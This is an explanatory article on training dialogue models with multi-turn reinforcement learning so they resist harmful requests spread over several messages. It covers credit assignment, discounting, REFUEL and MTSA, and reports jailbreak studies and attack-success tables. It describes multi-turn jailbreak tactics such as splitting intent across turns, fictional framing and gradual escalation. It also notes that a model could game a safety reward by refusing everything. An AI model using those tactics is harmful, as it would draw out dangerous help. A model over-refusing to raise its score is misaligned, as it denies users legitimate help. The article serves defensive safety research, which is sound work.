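# Multi-turn reinforcement learning with future rewards for making dialogue models robust to harmful requests

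## Why refusing single requests is not enough

Multi-turn reinforcement learning with future rewards is a way of training a chat model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, on whole conversations instead of single exchanges. In safety work its purpose is to make the model hold out against people who seek harmful help over several messages. During training, a scoring system judges how a conversation went after a given reply, and the score then makes that reply more or less likely in future. The methods differ in how much the later part of a conversation counts. Some shrink a reward the later it arrives, some count it in full, and some train on the last turn alone. (A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it.)

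All of them grew out of an older kind of training that deals with one request at a time. It works quite well on blunt requests but fails in other cases.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model trained only on large amounts of text will continue a harmful request about as readily as any other. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with the replies they want, which are refusals when the request is harmful, and adjust the model to make each word of those replies more probable. This teaches the model little beyond imitation, because the procedure doesn't compare good replies with bad ones or measure how bad a harmful answer would be.

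Reinforcement learning adds that comparison. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply given the conversation so far. Training shifts probability from some replies to others.

A reward steers the movement. It is a number that scores a reply or a whole conversation, and it usually comes from a second model, called the reward model. Developers build a reward model by showing people (or another AI model) two replies to the same request, asking which is better, and training the reward model to give the preferred reply the higher number.

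A reward model only approximates what its makers want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard can drift into text that scores well and is useless. Developers therefore charge the new policy for moving away from the old one. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a request x, a reply y, an old policy π₀ and a new policy π, training looks for the π that maximises

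E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's replies. This average is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. A larger β penalizes this difference more heavily.

The exact solution to this problem multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the old model refuses some harmful request 20% of the time and complies otherwise, and that a refusal earns +1 and a harmful answer −1. The best new policy refuses about 93% of the time with β at 0.5, but only about 40% of the time with β at 2. The penalty therefore preserves a model's bad habits along with its general abilities, so developers have to pick an intermediate value of β.

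Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm in this field, has the model write several replies to the same request, scores them, and reinforces those above the group's average while discouraging those below it. If every reply gets the same score, none is above or below average, so the scores provide no training signal. Training on openly harmful requests therefore stops improving a model once it refuses all of them equally well.

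Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of replies, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the new policy favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the old policy did. Behind it is the exact solution above, read backwards: if the best policy follows from the rewards, then the shift in a reply's probability can stand in for its reward.

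Mathematically, x could be either a single question or a transcript of twenty messages. The limit to single questions came from the data. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, noted that developers often ran refusal training on short, single-turn conversations, and that some defences trained against attacks used only single-turn ones.

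### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

The alternative is to treat a conversation the way reinforcement learning treats a game, as a series of choices in which each one affects what comes next. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen et al., 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, represents a conversation as a trajectory q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂ and so on to the last reply, where q is the user's message and r is the model's reply. *MTSA* (Guo, Li et al., 2025), a method for safety training over several turns, uses the same representation. The state is the transcript so far, including the newest user message, and the action is the model's next reply.

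Then the user writes again, and this is the uncertain part. The model's reply simply joins the transcript, but nobody knows in advance what the user will say to it. The survey writes the next message as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the history hₜ and on the reply:

qₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | hₜ, rₜ )

A refusal may make the user give up, rephrase or explain a legitimate purpose. A detailed answer may lead to a request for more detail. The model should then be judged on the expected total of its scores over the whole trajectory,

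J(π) = E[u₁ + u₂ + … ]

where uₜ is whatever matters at turn t, be it safety, correctness or the user's satisfaction. With a single turn the sum has one term and no next message to worry about, so ordinary refusal training is the special case in which the conversation ends after one reply.

A made-up example shows why scoring each reply on its own is not enough. At the second turn, the model can give either of two replies that are equally useful and harmless on their own. Conversations that continue from the first reply end in harmful help 60% of the time, perhaps because it accepts a premise that the user later exploits. For the second reply, the figure is 10%. A reward model applied only to the two replies gives them the same score, so training does not favor either. If a conversation loses one point for ending in harmful help, the expected losses are 0.6 and 0.1 points, which makes the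 second reply better. Methods differ in how much of that later loss they assign to the second turn and whether they reduce it for the delay.

Training only on the last reply of a longer conversation is a partial solution. The model sees the history and can learn to refuse at the moment when the harm would appear, but the earlier replies are fixed text that training does not change. Guo and colleagues argue that this creates a mismatch, which statisticians call covariate shift, between the transcripts in training and those the model meets in use, which its own earlier replies have shaped. After four accommodating replies, for example, the model may be in a conversation unlike any in its training data. They add that harm accumulates over a dialogue, so fixing only the last step should generalise poorly. The argument is plausible, but experiments are needed to show how much it matters in practice.

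The transcript also leaves out the user's purpose. The same series of questions about a medicine could come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner. People who want harmful help can exploit this by splitting their request into parts. Li, Han and colleagues describe one such tactic as a series of turns that "seem harmless in isolation" and only together amount to a harmful request. Other tactics set up a fictional frame early, or escalate so gradually that each message looks like a small step from the last. Software that monitors for misuse from outside the model faces the same difficulty. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on detecting such attempts, points out that scoring one prompt at a time cannot capture intent split across turns.

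### Measuring the problem

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives harmful help, so a lower ASR is safer. ASR is flawed when used alone, because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones such as a request for a soup recipe, would be worthless but have an ASR of zero.

Measuring only how often a model refuses harmful requests misses over-refusal, which is refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built its safety index around this problem. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless requests of the same type, and gives refusals more weight because the harms it covers are severe (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Training can have the same flaw. If the reward only penalizes harmful answers, a model can get a perfect score by refusing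 everything, and the KL penalty is the main thing that keeps it from doing so. Tests for over-refusal help, but they can only catch mistakes on the kinds of harmless request they include.

In August 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, gave the first large demonstration that good single-turn scores could be misleading. They had experienced human testers attack four defences that had done well against automated attacks. The testers used an ordinary chat window, with no access to the models' internals, and had 30 minutes per attempt. For each of 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark, up to three testers in turn tried to get the model to comply. Human reviewers and an AI classifier then checked the apparent successes.

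The human testers reached an attack success rate above 70% against defences whose published rates were in single digits. One of these defences, CYGNET, had a reported rate of 0% against earlier automated attacks, but the testers broke it on 70.4% of behaviours. On the other three defences, the testers' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate for six automated attacks, even though the combined rate counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six succeeded.

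The study cannot quite show that the extra turns made the human attacks more successful, because the automated attacks were single-turn programs, while the human attacks had both several turns and a skilled person behind them. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn, which suggests that the turns accounted for much of the difference, but nobody had the same testers try with a single message. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. The result does establish that a near-zero ASR on automated single-turn tests was a very poor predictor of what a determined person could get out of those models in half an hour.

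Those defences all ran on one small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the field has changed a good deal since. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is a broader and more recent study from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. It tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks within 1,456 conversations. Single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn ASR from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows nine of the models.

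| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 is probably the most instructive case. It looks nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but fails more than twice as often over several turns. More turns don't always make a model weaker, though. All three of Amazon's Nova models failed less often over several turns than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite, which gave in to a third of the single prompts, had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. These results differ from Cisco's earlier assessment of eight open-weight models (models whose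 parameters anyone can download), which found multi-turn rates two to ten times the single-turn rates.

Conley and Chang do not explain the reversal. The two columns come from different tests. Cisco's team chose the single prompts partly because they were known to be effective, and the multi-turn attacks used their own strategies, so the gap between the columns reflects the content of the attacks as well as the number of turns. The rates are also calculated per attack, not per conversation. A conversation with five attacks, one of which succeeds, adds one success and four failures, even though the user got something harmful. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack could well be higher than the rates in the table.

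Even with those reservations, success rates varied much more between models than between attack strategies. Averaged over all 15 models, the five main strategies succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time, but within any one strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart. Grok's multi-turn ASR was 88.30% without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, and 43.47% with it on the same tests. These figures suggest that resistance over several turns depends heavily on how developers build and configure a model, which is encouraging for efforts to train it in.

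Scale's 70% and Cisco's 88% are not comparable enough to show a trend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, avoids comparing published multi-turn rates because the studies it covers differ in the behaviours they test, the number of turns they allow, the model versions, the judges and the stopping rules.

Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that companies add to their products. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the products themselves. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO investigators triggered safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, then got round them and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. The agency ran too few trials to produce statistics or rank the four, and it withheld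 its methods, so it is unknown how much of the success came from working over several turns.

OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported generally more refusals and safer alternatives (IBTimes UK, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, 2026). This result is encouraging but limited, because the investigators had written those requests in response to the older model's answers. Someone using the newer model would have seen its refusals and tried something else.

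## How a later outcome is credited to an earlier reply

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much to blame each earlier reply when a conversation ends with the model giving harmful help. Most methods start from the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the end of the conversation.

### Returns, discounts and windows

For a conversation of T turns with a reward r_k at each turn k, the return from turn t is

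G_t = Σ γ^(k−t) r_k, for k from t to T

or, written out, r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) and so on up to the last turn. Rewards from before turn t don't enter the sum, since a reply cannot affect what came before it.

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every turn of delay. At γ = 1, a reward counts in full however late it comes. At γ = 0.9, it loses a tenth of its remaining value with each turn of delay. At γ = 0, only the current turn's reward counts, so each reply is judged on its own, as in single-turn training.

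Another way to limit the influence of future rewards is to use a credit window of K turns, which counts the current reward and those of the next K turns and ignores any later ones. Developers can also discount rewards within the window. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026; two unrelated papers from the same year share the name) did this for agents that answer questions by searching through documents. It credited each turn with the rewards from that turn and the next two, using a discount factor of 0.8 per turn.

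In an example conversation of five turns, the first four replies are harmless and the fifth gives harmful help. If the only reward is −1 for the harm, and rewards within the window are not discounted, the returns are as follows.

| Turn | Reward | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0 | One-turn window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
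| 4 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the model gives a harmful reply at turn 5. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the opening reply receives the same penalty as the harmful one, and with γ = 0.9 it receives 0.9⁴, or about two thirds, of that penalty. With a one-turn window, the penalty reaches back only to turn 4, so if the model made its real mistake at turn 2, that reply would receive no penalty.

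Developers also want the model to be useful, so suppose that each of the four harmless replies earns 0.2 for helpfulness.

| Turn | Reward | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0 | One-turn window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.03 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.19 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.43 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For the same conversation, the first reply's return is now negative at γ = 1 and slightly positive at γ = 0.9. Discounting at 0.9 reduces the final penalty by a third but reduces the earlier helpfulness rewards by less. In this example, the return changes sign at γ ≈ 0.92.

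### From return to advantage

A positive return does not by itself mean that training will favour the reply. If it did, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Even at γ = 1, with the same rewards and a harmful ending, the first reply would have a return of 0 in a six-turn conversation and +2.8 in a twenty-turn one, only because the longer conversation has more helpful turns.

Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better a reply did than a baseline. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines it as

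A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the conversation so far and a is the reply. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after that reply, and V(s) is the expected return at that point, averaged over the replies the model might give. The update makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Subtracting V makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction. It lowers the score of every possible reply by the same amount, and because the replies' probabilities must add up to one, this shift has no effect on the average update.

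A second conversation starts from the same user message as the one in the table and has the same four helpful turns, but at turn 5 the model refuses and earns 0. Its first reply has a return of 0.8 at γ = 1 and 0.69 at γ = 0.9. If the baseline is the average of the two first replies' returns, the first reply that led to harm has an advantage of −0.5 at γ = 1 and −0.33 at γ = 0.9. With this baseline, discounting no longer changes the sign and only makes the negative signal about a third weaker.

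That result depends on comparing each return only with comparable returns, and not every method does this. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced GTPO, a method for training models that solve problems by writing and running code over several turns. GTPO computes a discounted return for every turn, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of the returns from all turns in all the sampled conversations.

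At γ = 0.9, the average return across all ten turns of the two conversations above is −0.05. The harmful conversation's first reply has a return of +0.03, which is above this average, so the update makes it more likely. At γ = 1, the same reply has a return of −0.2, which is below the average of −0.1, so the update makes it less likely. The discount factor can therefore change the direction of an individual update when the baseline is pooled across conversations. Even at γ = 0.9, the update reinforces the safe conversation's first reply about nine times as strongly, so over many samples the model should still come to favor the safer reply.

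In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also pool their baseline across turns. They argue that the resulting error is small and shrinks as the group of sampled conversations grows. Their method trains agents that carry out tasks in apps, such as changing an alarm. After each turn, software reruns the checks that define success, and the turn earns a reward for any increase in the share passed. Neither ProCredit nor GTPO is a safety method, but both isolate the effect of the discount factor more directly than most safety work does.

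### Reasons to discount, and the cost

The usual reason for discounting is to reduce noise. By turn 5, four more user messages and four more replies have shaped the outcome, so the same first reply may come before a harmful ending in one sample and a safe ending in the next. Each sampled return is therefore a poor estimate of what the reply contributed. A discount shrinks distant rewards and their noise, but it also understates any real long-range effect. Tao and colleagues' search agents did best with moderate windows and worse with the longest, which the team attributes to noise from loosely related later turns.

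Another reason to discount later rewards is that the later turns may never happen. If a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each turn, a reward k turns away arrives with probability 0.9^k, which is the weight that γ = 0.9 gives it. This argument is weaker if the training conversations already end at realistic points, because the discount then counts the same risk twice. Some discounting still seems reasonable in that case, because a simulated user's tenth message is probably a worse guide to real people than the second.

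Discounting also encourages a model to finish in fewer turns. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, trained a small model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "larger" or "smaller" after each guess. With lower values of the discount factor γ, the model used fewer turns and approached the roughly 5.6 guesses that an optimal halving strategy needs. Finishing quickly was desirable in that game, but it isn't in every task.

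Ma and colleagues calculated how much this preference reduces credit in longer tasks. Inserting a turn that changes nothing into the middle of a conversation delays every later reward by one turn, so the credit that earlier turns receive from those rewards falls by a fraction 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, one inserted turn reduces that credit by 5%, and ten reduce it by about 40%. At γ = 1, there is no reduction. They call this a length tax because it depends only on the number of turns, not on whether they were needed.

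Removing the discount (γ = 1 instead of 0.95) raised the share of tasks the agents completed by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Only the 3-point gain is close to the variation between training runs. With the discount, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 24 turns on hard tasks instead of 31, and its success rate on them was 9.8% instead of 19.4%, apparently because it had learned to stop before it finished.

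An extra turn has the opposite effect when the later reward is a safety penalty. Because the reward is negative, discounting it over one more turn raises the earlier returns. In the five-turn conversation with no helpfulness rewards, one idle turn before the harm would reduce the penalty on the first reply from 0.656 to 0.590 at γ = 0.9. A discounted penalty therefore slightly favours replies that postpone harm over those that cause it immediately, although avoiding harm still scores best. Ma and colleagues did not test this case, because the final outcome in their tasks was worth either 0 or 1.

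The more serious problem is that early replies receive a weaker signal when harm comes late. If the harmful reply is at turn 20, the first reply receives 13.5% of the penalty at γ = 0.9 and 38% at γ = 0.95. Gradual escalation follows this pattern, with an early concession and harm many messages later. A small share of the penalty may be appropriate in most conversations, where a reply nineteen turns back has little to do with the outcome, but a fixed γ applies the same discount when the early reply was decisive.

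Ding and colleagues' results offer only weak support for discounting. They tried four values of γ on two mathematics benchmarks and got the best average, 46.9%, at 0.9, against 46.2% at 1.0 and about 45% at 0.5 and 0.7. However, the scores for γ = 1.0 are identical to those of a run that also lacked another component of the method, a partial reward for failed attempts whose code resembles successful code. Among the runs without that component, the average was 45.3% with discounting and 46.2% without it. The differences are small, and the conversations had at most three turns, so a γ of 0.9 reduced any reward by at most 19%. ProCredit's agents took up to 50 turns, which makes its evidence against discounting considerably stronger for long interactions.

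### One score for the whole conversation

GRPO in its usual form does without turn-by-turn returns. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gave every word of answer i in a group the same advantage,

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

where R_i is the reward for that answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. To use this for dialogue, developers treat the whole conversation as one long answer, so that all its replies share one advantage. As Liu and colleagues point out, this in effect fixes γ at 1. Among safety methods, *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses GRPO in this way, with a reward for the last reply only.

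The limitation comes more from how people apply GRPO to conversations than from the algorithm itself. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each reasoning step, where the advantage at any point is the undiscounted sum of the normalised rewards that follow.

With a single terminal reward and γ = 1, turn-by-turn returns and whole-conversation scores are the same before any baseline is subtracted, so all five replies in the first table get −1 either way. They differ once individual turns have rewards. In the second table the rewards add up to −0.2, and ordinary GRPO would use that total for every reply, including the harmful one. The turn-by-turn return for the harmful reply is −1, because it leaves out the rewards for the four earlier helpful answers, which offset most of the penalty in the shared total.

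Scoring a whole dialogue with one total is older than large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wanted to make conversation livelier, since models trained to predict one line at a time tended to get stuck repeating "I don't know what you are talking about". They had two copies of a small neural network talk to each other for up to five turns. Each utterance earned a reward for being easy to answer, adding something new and fitting the context, and they used the undiscounted total to reinforce every utterance in the dialogue. Human judges preferred the new system's dialogues to an earlier system's by 72% to 12%, but preferred its single replies by only 40% to 36%. So a shared score can teach a model something that matters mainly over several turns.

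Giving every reply in a conversation the same advantage misassigns credit when the conversation contains both good and bad replies. Suppose four conversations start from the same message, and two end in harmful help (−1) while two end safely (0). The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every reply in the safe conversations gets an advantage of +1 and every reply in the harmful ones gets −1. Now suppose that in one of the safe conversations the model accepted a dangerous premise at turn 2 and avoided giving harmful help only by refusing at turn 5. The update reinforces the mistake as strongly as the refusal. Similarly, if one of the harmful conversations contains a careful reply at turn 2 and a lapse at turn 5, the update makes the careful reply less likely.

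Some of this averages out over many samples. If accepting the premise usually leads to harm, most conversations where the model accepts it will score badly, and the model will learn not to accept it. But this takes a lot of data because, as *RTPO* (2026) explains, the shared advantage mixes a turn's effect with the effects of earlier context and later chance events. Training may never correct a flaw that rarely changes the outcome.

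Studies of reasoning and search suggest that such mismatches are common. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed steps in 20% to 40% of correct solutions from various models, and the share stayed at around 30% during training while accuracy improved. The opposite error is also frequent. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that 44% of the penalized intermediate steps in a search agent trained with ordinary GRPO were probably correct. The proportions could be quite different in safety conversations, because judging whether turn 2 of a conversation was a mistake is much harder than judging whether a line of algebra was.

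Ma and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether turn-level credit helps. They trained one set of agents with progress added to the shared score for the whole attempt, and another with the same total plus separate credit for each turn. Turn-level credit raised task completion by 6.1 percentage points for the smallest model, 3.4 for the middle one and 2.2 for the largest. Adding progress to the shared score without turn-level credit gave no consistent gain over ordinary GRPO.

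Turn-by-turn returns solve the problem in the earlier example only if something marks turn 2 as bad. If the only reward is a final 0 for the safe ending, every turn in that conversation has a return of 0 at any γ. If a judge gave turn 2 a reward of −0.5, the returns at γ = 1 would be −0.5 for turns 1 and 2 and 0 for the rest, so the refusal at turn 5 would no longer be penalised for the earlier mistake. But the judge would have to recognise the mistake when it happened, and it would not penalise a reply that looks harmless on its own. Detecting the effect of such a reply would require comparing what happens after it with what happens after a different reply at the same point.

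## Comparing two continuations of the same conversation

Two continuations of the same conversation are easy to compare with a chat model because its only memory of the conversation is the transcript. Developers can cut the transcript off after any user message, feed it back in and have the model answer again. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a reset, and it isn't possible with a robot acting in the physical world. The one complication is that another model has to play the user after the new answer, because the real user's later messages responded to the original reply.

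*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, a training method based on resets. REFUEL samples two replies to the same user message, finishes the conversation from each, and scores both finished conversations. The difference between the scores is the training signal for the two replies. Both conversations are identical before those replies, so nothing earlier can explain the difference.

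Gao and colleagues were working on helpfulness. In 2025 Guo and colleagues took over the same loss for MTSA, their safety method.

### Deriving the loss

Let s be the conversation up to the newest user message and y a possible reply. REFUEL has a terminal reward, a single number r for the finished conversation, with no discount. The Q-value Q(s, y) is then the average final score of conversations in which the model gives reply y and carries on with its current policy, π_old. Each round of training looks for the new policy that maximises

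E[Q(s, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

This is the penalised objective from single-turn training with two changes. The Q-value replaces the immediate reward, and the penalty is for moving away from the policy at the start of the round rather than from the original model. The developer sets η, and 1/η corresponds to β, so a larger η allows a larger change.

The exact solution has the same form as in the single-turn case:

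π_new(y|s) = π_old(y|s) · exp(η Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every reply the model could possibly write, which is hopeless. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(s, y) = (1/η) · [ log( π_new(y|s) / π_old(y|s) ) + log Z(s) ]

Z depends on the conversation so far but not on the reply. For another reply y′ to the same message, the same log Z(s) appears, and subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

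Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′) = (1/η) · [ log( π_new(y|s) / π_old(y|s) ) − log( π_new(y′|s) / π_old(y′|s) ) ]

The training program can compute everything on the right, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. It doesn't know the Q-values on the left. Gao and colleagues replace them with the scores of the two finished conversations, r and r′, and adjust the new policy to minimise

( (1/η) · [ log( π_new(y|s) / π_old(y|s) ) − log( π_new(y′|s) / π_old(y′|s) ) ] − (r − r′) )²

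averaged over many pairs. This is ordinary least-squares regression. It needs no critic, which for a large language model would mean keeping a second large model in memory.

Suppose reply A leads to a conversation that scores 0.9, reply B leads to one that scores 0.1, and η is 1. At the start of the round the two policies are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.8², or 0.64. The loss reaches zero when the odds of A over B have risen by a factor of e^0.8, about 2.2. If the two replies were equally likely before, A now has 69% of their combined probability. Two more rounds with the same scores would raise this to about 92%, because each round measures the penalty from the latest policy.

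DPO relies on the same cancellation of Z, but its loss depends only on which reply is better, and it keeps falling as the gap between them widens. REFUEL's loss has a definite target for that gap, so it penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. If the scores had been 0.51 and 0.49, DPO would have treated the pair exactly as before, while REFUEL would have raised the odds by only 2%. However, REFUEL needs a value of η that suits the scale of the rewards. Gao and colleagues used 100 and then 10 with one reward model, and 1 with another.

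### How much one pair of rollouts can tell

The score of a finished rollout is one sample from a distribution whose average is the Q-value. The difference between the scores of two independent rollouts is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values. It is often wrong, but not systematically too high or too low. Least squares can learn from such noisy estimates because the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is their average.

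The noise can be severe, though. Take the two replies from the first section that lead to harmful help 60% and 10% of the time, with harmful help penalized by one point. The true difference in Q-value is 0.5, but a single pair of rollouts can only give 1, 0 or -1. In 54% of pairs, only the riskier reply ends in harm, so the difference is 1. In 42%, both conversations end the same way and the difference is 0. In the other 4%, only the safer reply ends in harm, so the difference is -1 and the update pushes the model in the wrong direction. The average is the correct 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.57, which is larger than the true difference.

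A hundred such pairs would reduce the error to about 0.06. But the model almost never writes the same reply twice, so training has to average across similar conversations, and how well that works depends on how the network generalises. One alternative is to train a critic to estimate Q-values from many conversations. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* does this and then uses the learned Q-value as the reward in ordinary single-turn training.

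Even so, comparing two rollouts assigns credit much more precisely than giving a whole conversation one score. The second rollout serves as a baseline, like V(s) in the definition of the advantage, but it is a single sample instead of an average. If the simulated user is unusually persistent, both conversations will tend to score badly, and much of that effect cancels out in the comparison. The update also applies only to the replies at the point where the conversations split, so a refusal at turn 5 doesn't reinforce a mistake at turn 2.

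This precision requires generating a lot of text, because two finished conversations yield information about only one turn. To generate less, Gao and colleagues pick one turn at random from each conversation. A round of training with 64,100 conversations of up to five turns took two hours on eight H100 chips.

### Learning from conversations the model wrote

REFUEL also addresses covariate shift, the mismatch between the transcripts a model is trained on and those it encounters in use. In a hypothetical case, a model handles 98% of ordinary conversations correctly but fails half the time once it has accepted a dangerous premise. If 5% of the training transcripts contain such a premise, its error rate in training is about 4%. If its own behavior leads it to accept the premise in 40% of real attacks, its error rate in use is about 21%, which the developers could not tell from the training figures.

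Gao and colleagues trace the problem to 2011 work on imitation learning, where programs that copied an expert did badly once their own small errors led them into situations the expert had never been in. To address this, they have the current model write the history as well as the reply, and they collect new conversations in every round. This removes most of the mismatch on the model's side, but not the difference between a simulated user and real people.

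Their main experiment separates the effect of the model's own histories from that of future rewards. They trained Llama-3-8B-it, a small open model from Meta, on prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning and general chat tasks, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B-it playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's dialogues with the untrained model's on 500 test prompts. The table gives the trained model's win rate, averaged over five turns. RLOO, like GRPO, compares each sample with others for the same prompt, and REBEL uses the single-turn form of REFUEL's squared loss.

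| Loss | Dataset histories, last reply only | Dataset histories, future reward | Own histories, last reply only | Own histories, future reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 44.3% | 50.2% | 48.0% | not tested |
| DPO | 51.6% | 52.7% | 53.7% | not tested |
| REBEL | 51.5% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 56.3% (REFUEL, first round) |

The gap between 54.2% and 56.3% in the bottom row is the closest to a direct test of future reward. The "last reply only" runs with the model's own histories used conversations of one to five turns in equal numbers, so they trained replies at every position, but without any reward for what came after the reply. Adding that reward gained about 2 points. The model trained on future rewards was slightly behind at the first turn (54.6% against 55.2%) and almost 4 points ahead at the third and fourth turns, as one would expect if the training taught it to plan.

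A two-point difference is small, since a single win rate from 500 test conversations has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The two runs also used different values of η. Future rewards did come out ahead in all four comparisons the table allows, which strengthens the evidence for them. Gao and colleagues also found that their 8-billion-parameter model overtook the 70-billion-parameter one in longer dialogues, at turns four and five, but the larger model had the better average over all five turns, 61.2%.

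Another experiment took the user's questions from existing dialogues, so they didn't react to the model's replies. REFUEL again did best, with 82.8% on Anthropic's HH dialogues against 80.2% for training only the last reply, and 79.6% on UltraInteract against 73.4%. (HH contains harmful requests, but GPT-4 judged only which dialogue was more helpful.)

In the same experiment, combining future rewards with histories from the dataset cut the win rate on UltraInteract from 70.4% to 34.4% with the REBEL loss, and from 67.2% to 33.3% with RLOO. Covariate shift alone can't explain this, because training on only the last reply with the same kind of histories did not cause a similar drop.

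Gao and colleagues also prove a performance guarantee. Over N rounds of training on conversations of H turns, at least one of the resulting policies falls short of a comparison policy's expected reward by no more than a constant times

H · √(1/N) + H · √(C_s · C_y · ε)

The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the regression has an average squared error of at most ε on conversations that the current policy produces. Second, the current policy has a reasonable chance of reaching the same conversations and giving the same replies as the comparison policy. C_s is the largest factor by which the comparison policy is more likely than the current policy to reach some conversation, and C_y is the corresponding factor for giving some reply.

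Coverage is the main assumption of concern in safety training. If a careful policy would always decline at some point with a reply that the current model gives once in 10,000 attempts, then C_y is at least 10,000, and the bound multiplies the typical regression error by at least 100. The ratios can be far larger when replies are whole paragraphs, so the theorem can't predict how well a real chat model will do. The theorem also assumes that training starts from a completely random policy, and the first term of its bound shrinks only over many rounds, while the experiment had two. Still, the theorem points to a real weakness, since a model that never refuses cannot discover from its own samples that refusing works better. The guarantee covers only reward, so it offers no protection against a reward model that scores harmful conversations too generously.

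The proof does show one advantage of working with differences. The regression only has to learn how much better one reply is than another, not how good a situation is overall. Gao and colleagues show that this requirement is strictly weaker than the one in an earlier analysis of natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm.

### From helpfulness to safety

MTSA trains a simulated attacker and a defender in alternation for three rounds. The attacker starts as Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, which Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 synthetic conversations chosen for variety. In these conversations, the attacker reasons about the state of the dialogue before each message. In every round, they draw 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts from larger pools, and the attacker pursues each harmful goal against the defender for up to five turns.

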